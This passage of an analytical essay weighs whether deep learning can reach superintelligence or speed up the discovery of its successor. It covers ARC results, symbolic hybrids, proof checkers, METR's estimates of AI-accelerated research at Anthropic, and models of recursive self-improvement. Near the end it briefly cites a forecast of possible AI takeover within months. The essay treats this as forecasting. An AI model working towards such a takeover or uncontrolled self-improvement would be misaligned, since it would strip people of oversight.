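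The ARC scores also count indirectly against the claim that these tasks require something other than deep learning. Chollet was right that LLMs without reasoning couldn't do them, and the methods did change. But every change that mattered, from test-time training to reinforcement learning on written reasoning, kept the deep network and trained it by gradient descent. In Genewein and colleagues' terms, these changes were evolutions rather than shifts.

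None of this makes Astra an AGI, and ARC Prize doesn't claim it is. The games have fixed rules, a definite end and no randomness, whereas a scientist usually has to decide which question to ask and may never find out whether the answer was right.

### The case for symbols

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus gives a simple example of what he thinks neural networks lack. Suppose someone shows you that 1010 becomes 1010, 0100 becomes 0100 and 0010 becomes 0010, then asks what 1111 becomes. Almost everyone answers 1111. A simple network trained on such examples will tend to answer 1110.

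The reason is in the training rule. The gradient for a weight leaving an input is proportional to that input:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta\, x$$

where $\delta$ is the error signal at the unit the weight leads to. The last digit was always 0 in training, so $x$ was 0, the gradient was 0 and the weight never changed. The network had no way to learn that the last digit matters. A person uses a rule, "the output is whatever the input is", which contains a variable and works for values the person has never seen. A one-line program does the same.

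Transformers mostly avoid this failure because they use the same weights at every position and can learn to copy in one position and then do it in another. Marcus argues more broadly that a system needs explicit rules and variables to reliably apply what it knows outside its training data. He favours hybrids that add these to a neural network.

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, is more concerned with new ideas. He told Transformer that an LLM is like a very dense net whose holes shrink with more data and parameters but never disappear. In his view, people keep revising a graph of linked concepts, which is how our ancestors could have arrived at ideas such as number and entropy. An LLM's weights are fixed, so it can recombine the concepts it has stored but can't add to them. He wants to attach a symbolic procedure that can add new concepts.

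The first demonstration from Cao's company doesn't settle much. Its system, asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced something similar. Scientists have published on butterfly-inspired lattices for decades, so neither system needed a new concept. Cao's claim also depends on how much recombination can produce. Every computer program combines a few basic operations, yet programs can express an unlimited number of new ideas.

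### Programs and proofs

Program synthesis is one way to build the kind of hybrid these critics want. The system searches for a short program that turns every example input into the right output, then runs it on the new input. Checking a program against the examples is quick and rules out most wrong programs.

Finding the program is the hard part. If a library has 100 operations and the rule takes five steps, there are $100^5$, or 10 billion, possible programs. If a neural network, given the puzzle, narrows each step to five plausible operations, only $5^5$, or 3,125, programs remain. Chollet favours using neural networks to guide the search in this way, and co-founded a company, Ndea, to work on it.

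Symbolic search can solve some abstract reasoning puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, and Case and Danger say the combination beats either part alone. They don't want a return to purely symbolic AI. Their result shows that solving these puzzles isn't inherently expensive, though frontier LLMs now solve most of the ones AlexNot can't.

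LLMs have started writing the programs themselves. ARC Prize gave its first 2026 milestone prize to a small open model that plays ARC-AGI-3 by writing Python code, running it and looking at the results. Astra went further in a maze game, in a test where it could run code. It began with a program for finding its way, added another for combat when it met guards, and wrote a third to predict their patrols. It then checked the predictions against what happened on the screen. In the official tests, it kept notes in a shorthand it had made up, such as "retract10 to2" for moving part of a mechanism.

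Proof checkers are a stricter partner. Suppose a model claims that the first $n$ odd numbers always add up to $n^2$. Testing a million cases would convince many people, but a checker such as Lean would reject it. It would accept a proof that the claim holds for $n=1$ and that, whenever it holds for $n$, it holds for the next number too:

$$n^2 + (2n+1) = (n+1)^2$$

A formal proof checker such as Lean rejects an LLM's proof if it has a gap, however persuasive it sounds. This matters most when the proof is too long for anyone to read. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, ran to 17.4 million lines before Anthropic used Claude to shorten it to 76,000. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

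### Who gets the credit

Marcus had argued for symbolic world models for almost a decade when ARC Prize published Astra's notes. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and uses such models. He also questioned how robust the ability is and expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

Marcus deserves some of the credit. The most capable model so far writes rules down, and people who thought networks would do everything through intuition have to explain why. But Marcus has argued for both symbols and new architectures, and these are separate claims. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody designed Astra's shorthand or gave it a library of maze operations. If the network learned to write its own symbols because doing so earned more reward, deep learning produced the structure that its critics expected engineers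 to add.

This is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't explained how Astra works. ARC Prize gives models no tools in its standard test, but it can't tell whether a company runs extra software behind its own interface. If OpenAI turned out to have built a symbolic reasoner into Astra, and the scores collapsed without it, Marcus would have a much stronger case.

People wrote the proof checker Lean and its rules of logic, and replacing them with a neural network would lose the guarantee that a checked proof is correct. Yet mathematicians had proof checkers for decades without a large increase in new proofs, because they lacked something that could find proofs. A system that combines a network with a proof checker counts as deep learning under the reading adopted earlier, but deep learning isn't enough by itself if "enough" includes certainty.

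Cao's version of the objection has held up best, because a system can play a game with fixed rules or prove a known conjecture without deciding that an entirely new concept is worth having. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained only on what people knew before Newton, which would be a fairer test. Cao could also use it to try to show that his symbolic procedure finds something the network alone can't.

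## Whether deep learning could produce its own successor

Deep learning could fall short of superintelligence and still lead to its own successor, as long as the successor would have arrived much later without the work of deep learning systems. That depends on whether these systems can contribute the kind of idea a successor needs and how much they speed up the search for it.

### Whether a system can invent what it lacks

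*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report, describes a strong contrary view without endorsing it. On this view, current systems may not even be able to invent the architectures that could reach AGI. Combining neural networks with symbolic methods, or building good world models, would take creative leaps that the systems can't reliably make, so people would have to make the breakthrough.

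This view seems to assume that a system can't design an ability it doesn't have. But people can't fly or multiply ten-digit numbers in a microsecond, and they have built machines that do both. A language model with frozen weights could similarly write a learning algorithm for another network, test it and save the results in files. Marblestone had this possibility in mind when he suggested that an LLM might invent continual learning.

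The assumption is more plausible if, as Cao believes, the missing ability is forming new concepts. Lacking that ability would stop a model from being superintelligent, and also from inventing its successor if the successor depends on a fundamentally new concept.

However, a large advance may not need a new concept. The transformer combined attention, connections that let signals skip layers, and a method for keeping signals at a steady size, all of which researchers had published by 2016. Its inventors saw that a network built mainly from attention did not need the parts that read text one token at a time. A system that only recombined known ideas might have found the same design if it could try enough combinations and judge the results well.

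### What AI has contributed to original research

Mathematics provides the most impressive examples, including the hundreds of manuscripts already mentioned.

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI models to improve at AI research the way they improved at mathematics. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes his account of that improvement, in which models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous problem with a $1 million reward. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics current models do best, where enormous persistence turns up many results that people had missed. This is true of some AI research, such as speeding up a piece of code, where an agent can try a thousand changes and time each one. But Lean can check a proof with little computation, while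 finding out whether a new architecture beats transformers at full size could take a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how well AI models do AI research, much of it from AI companies. Anthropic compared its models' choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The companies report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. Academic studies are also mixed. One found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another found that models were weak at choosing what to work on and at doing the work.

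### How much faster AI research is going

The leading AI companies say that AI now does a large share of their work. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than four fifths of the code the company published in May 2026, up from "low single-digits" before February 2025, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on running AI models for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

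AI can do a much larger share of the work without making research faster. According to the RAND report, more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial described in the same report, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Later models are far more capable, but the trial is a good reason to distrust self-reported gains.

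METR tried to measure from inside Anthropic how fast the company's models are improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

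The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also noted METR's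 conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation has to be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. Both views are reasonable, since METR's confidence interval includes speedups above and below a factor of two.

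Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, yet progress has only roughly doubled. They may be exaggerating, but the two figures are compatible even if they aren't. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

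$$\frac{1}{0.45 + 0.55/12} \approx 2$$

Even infinitely fast AI workers would raise this only to about 2.2 unless they could also reduce the need for experiments.

### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help researchers find better algorithms. The gains have to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In simplified notation, their condition is

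$$r \times e \times s > 1$$

Here $r$ is how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on Epoch's index, and $s$ is the number of points that better algorithms add.

They estimate $r$ at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. They put $s$ at about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or about 15 points for every tenfold gain. So $e$ has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index has to add more than about 15% to research effort.

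To estimate the actual value of $e$, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start of that period, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. If 16 points quadrupled productivity, each point added

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

By this estimate, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the effect of each extra point is growing.

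Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Much of the difference could come from how much people trust workers' reports. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to only 2% to 4% per point. At that rate, the loop would need to be roughly three to seven times stronger.

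As Smith summarises it, Naam's case also relies on diminishing returns, the exponentially growing resources that progress requires, and OpenAI data showing that AI automates only short pieces of research. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's November report weakens that argument. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the graph includes Anthropic's unreleased models, so Naam could reasonably have missed it.

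But faster progress doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop rather like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that must exceed one before small improvements compound from one generation to the next. Progress can be rapid while this number is below one, and the number can pass one before anyone notices a change in the speed of progress.

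Even a loop that sustains itself may do so only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Similarly, suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI keeps improving only one of them. Even if that step came to need no compute, the total would fall only by half.

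Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each AI generation takes to build the next shrinks rapidly towards zero. If one generation takes six months, the next three, and each later one half as long as the last, infinitely many generations would fit into a year. If training a generation always takes at least a month, no more than twelve would fit. Progress could still be faster than exponential, for instance if the improvement factor grew with each generation.

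Whether deep learning could produce its own successor depends more on which kinds of research AI speeds up than on the overall pace. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures. They think AI might make quick progress on benchmarks but contribute little to the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* also argues that better sample efficiency will probably require new paradigms.

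Yet a system searching for higher benchmark scores could find such a breakthrough without being asked for a new paradigm, as long as the new algorithm also raised the scores. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from little data and updates its weights during use, which is close to what Sutskever and Sutton say is missing.

### How soon a successor might arrive

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate a 25% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within about five. His estimate doesn't depend on AI doing any research.

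The law amounts to assuming that today is a random moment in the period when an approach is dominant. On that assumption, there is a 25% chance that today falls in the last quarter of the period, in which case the time remaining is at most a third of the time already passed.

Alexander's own list of landmarks provides a rough test of the law. He dates the multi-layer perceptron to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the law would have given a median wait of nine more years, but the actual wait was 34. Under the law, a wait at least that long had about a 21% chance, so the example doesn't refute it, but it does show that the delay can be much longer than a median of nine years might suggest.

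The field's growth could make the estimate too cautious. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that researchers will probably overcome whatever obstacles remain, partly because the field now has many more researchers. It reports that the main AI conferences were nine to ten times larger in 2025 than in 2012, or about 19% growth a year.

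Suppose progress depends on total research effort rather than time, and that effort keeps growing at this rate. The last few years then count for much more than the early ones, because more people were working. If $g$ is the growth rate and $a$ is the number of years since the last such advance, the chance of another reaches 25% after

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1 - e^{-ga}}{3}\right)$$

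years, where $g$ is about 0.173. Leaving out the 3 gives the median.

| Advance of similar size | Years since the last one | 25% chance, counting years | 25% chance, counting effort | Median, counting years | Median, counting effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 1.4 years | 9 years | 3.4 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5.3 years | 1.6 years | 16 years | 3.8 years |

The shorter estimates assume that new ideas haven't become harder to find. Alexander thinks they do get harder to find, and that growing fields usually need their extra researchers just to keep advances coming at about the same rate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith describes, also conclude that this is probably happening in AI research. If so, the original estimates of three and five years may be closer to the truth.

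Even with a correct estimate, we wouldn't know whether the next large advance leads to superintelligence. The advance could also come from people who made little use of AI, so its arrival wouldn't prove that deep learning produced its own successor. Deep learning will have led to its successor if, for example, AI helps researchers find the new paradigm in five years instead of ten. Making existing models cheaper wouldn't count if people still searched for the new idea at the same speed as before.

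### How much work would remain

Steven Byrnes expects people to find the new paradigm, with LLMs helping about as much as a good programming library does. He also thinks only 0 to 30 person-years of research would then remain before superintelligence. If he is right about both, deep learning could do most of the world's AI research and still contribute little to the final step, because little research would be left to speed up.

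*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a final stretch that takes much more research. At one point, 330,000 copies of an AI researcher work at 57 times human speed, doing about 1.6 million person-years of work in a month. This overstates the effort if the copies get in each other's way. One defender of the scenario suggested that so many copies might be worth only as much as 100 researchers working 50 times faster. Combined with the scenario's 57-fold speed, that gives about 24,000 person-years in a month, still 800 times Byrnes's upper figure.

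Byrnes bases his estimate on the idea that intelligence has a fairly simple core. He expects the brain-like paradigm to do nothing beyond what LLMs can already do until researchers have nearly all of that core, and to improve enormously soon afterwards. He thinks any smaller problems should be easy to solve because neuroscientists have already written around 100,000 papers on the details of how the brain works.

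His critics reply that a weaker version of the new paradigm will come first. Developers would probably combine it with LLMs and run it on enormous computers before anyone could make it efficient. One critic pointed out that evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which must be useful, so if the brain's algorithm consists of, say, twenty innovations, a machine with only some of them should already be useful.

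Another participant objected that researchers may not copy the innovations in the order they evolved. The steam engine developed from simpler working machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing useful until the last piece is in place. The evolutionary argument therefore shows that useful intermediate versions exist, but not that researchers will build them.

AlphaZero's history can support either side. It went from random play to beating the best chess programs within hours, which Byrnes sees as a model for the next paradigm. But AI as a whole took years to get from skilled amateur to world champion at both chess and Go. One critic estimated that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much compute for strongly superhuman play as for skilled human play. If compute grew fourfold a year, that increase would take roughly two and a half to four years.

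A company that already had 300 times the necessary compute could make the same jump in a single training run. The pace therefore depends heavily on how efficient the first useful version is. If it needs the world's largest data centre, its developers will have to wait for more chips or better algorithms. But if it runs on a few machines, they could use the data centres built for LLMs to take it much further almost immediately.

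A gradual rise could also be very fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote the best-known argument for gradual progress in 2018. According to the RAND report, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that after METR's November findings, Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. By contrast, the RAND report describes a view that superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research, because new hardware, data or theoretical insights would still take time.

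### Why researchers might neglect a better approach

All these estimates could be too optimistic if researchers keep overlooking the successor because it runs badly on available computers. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this problem the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. An idea wins the lottery when it suits existing hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

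Deep learning lost this lottery at first. Researchers had backpropagation by the 1980s, but the processors of the time were poor at doing many simple calculations at once. Deep learning won later because graphics chips turned out to be good at the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Hooker cites a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

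A rival method that needs a fifth as many operations as a transformer, but performs them at a fiftieth of the speed on today's chips, would take ten times as long to train. Most laboratories would reasonably drop it. Spiking networks may have this problem, since their units are inactive most of the time and today's chips work best when every unit does the same thing at once. A company could design a chip for them, but it would hesitate to spend the money before a large spiking network had shown good results, and a large one is hard to train without the chip.

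The hardware lottery explains how a good approach could go unnoticed, but it isn't evidence that any particular neglected approach is good. Many ideas that run slowly on current hardware would also be disappointing on perfect hardware. Companies have a strong incentive to look for better approaches, because a method that cut the cost of training tenfold would be worth billions of dollars.

AI could make the hardware lottery worse. A coding agent has seen far more programs for transformers than for spiking networks, and it gets quicker, clearer results when it improves a design that already works. If laboratories reward agents for such improvements, the agents will mostly extend the transformer's lead. But AI could also make unusual designs much easier to try. Getting a new kind of network to run efficiently on an existing chip can take specialists months, but it is the sort of easily checked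 programming that agents do well. With an agent's help, a small team could test its idea at a reasonable size before asking anyone to build a new chip.
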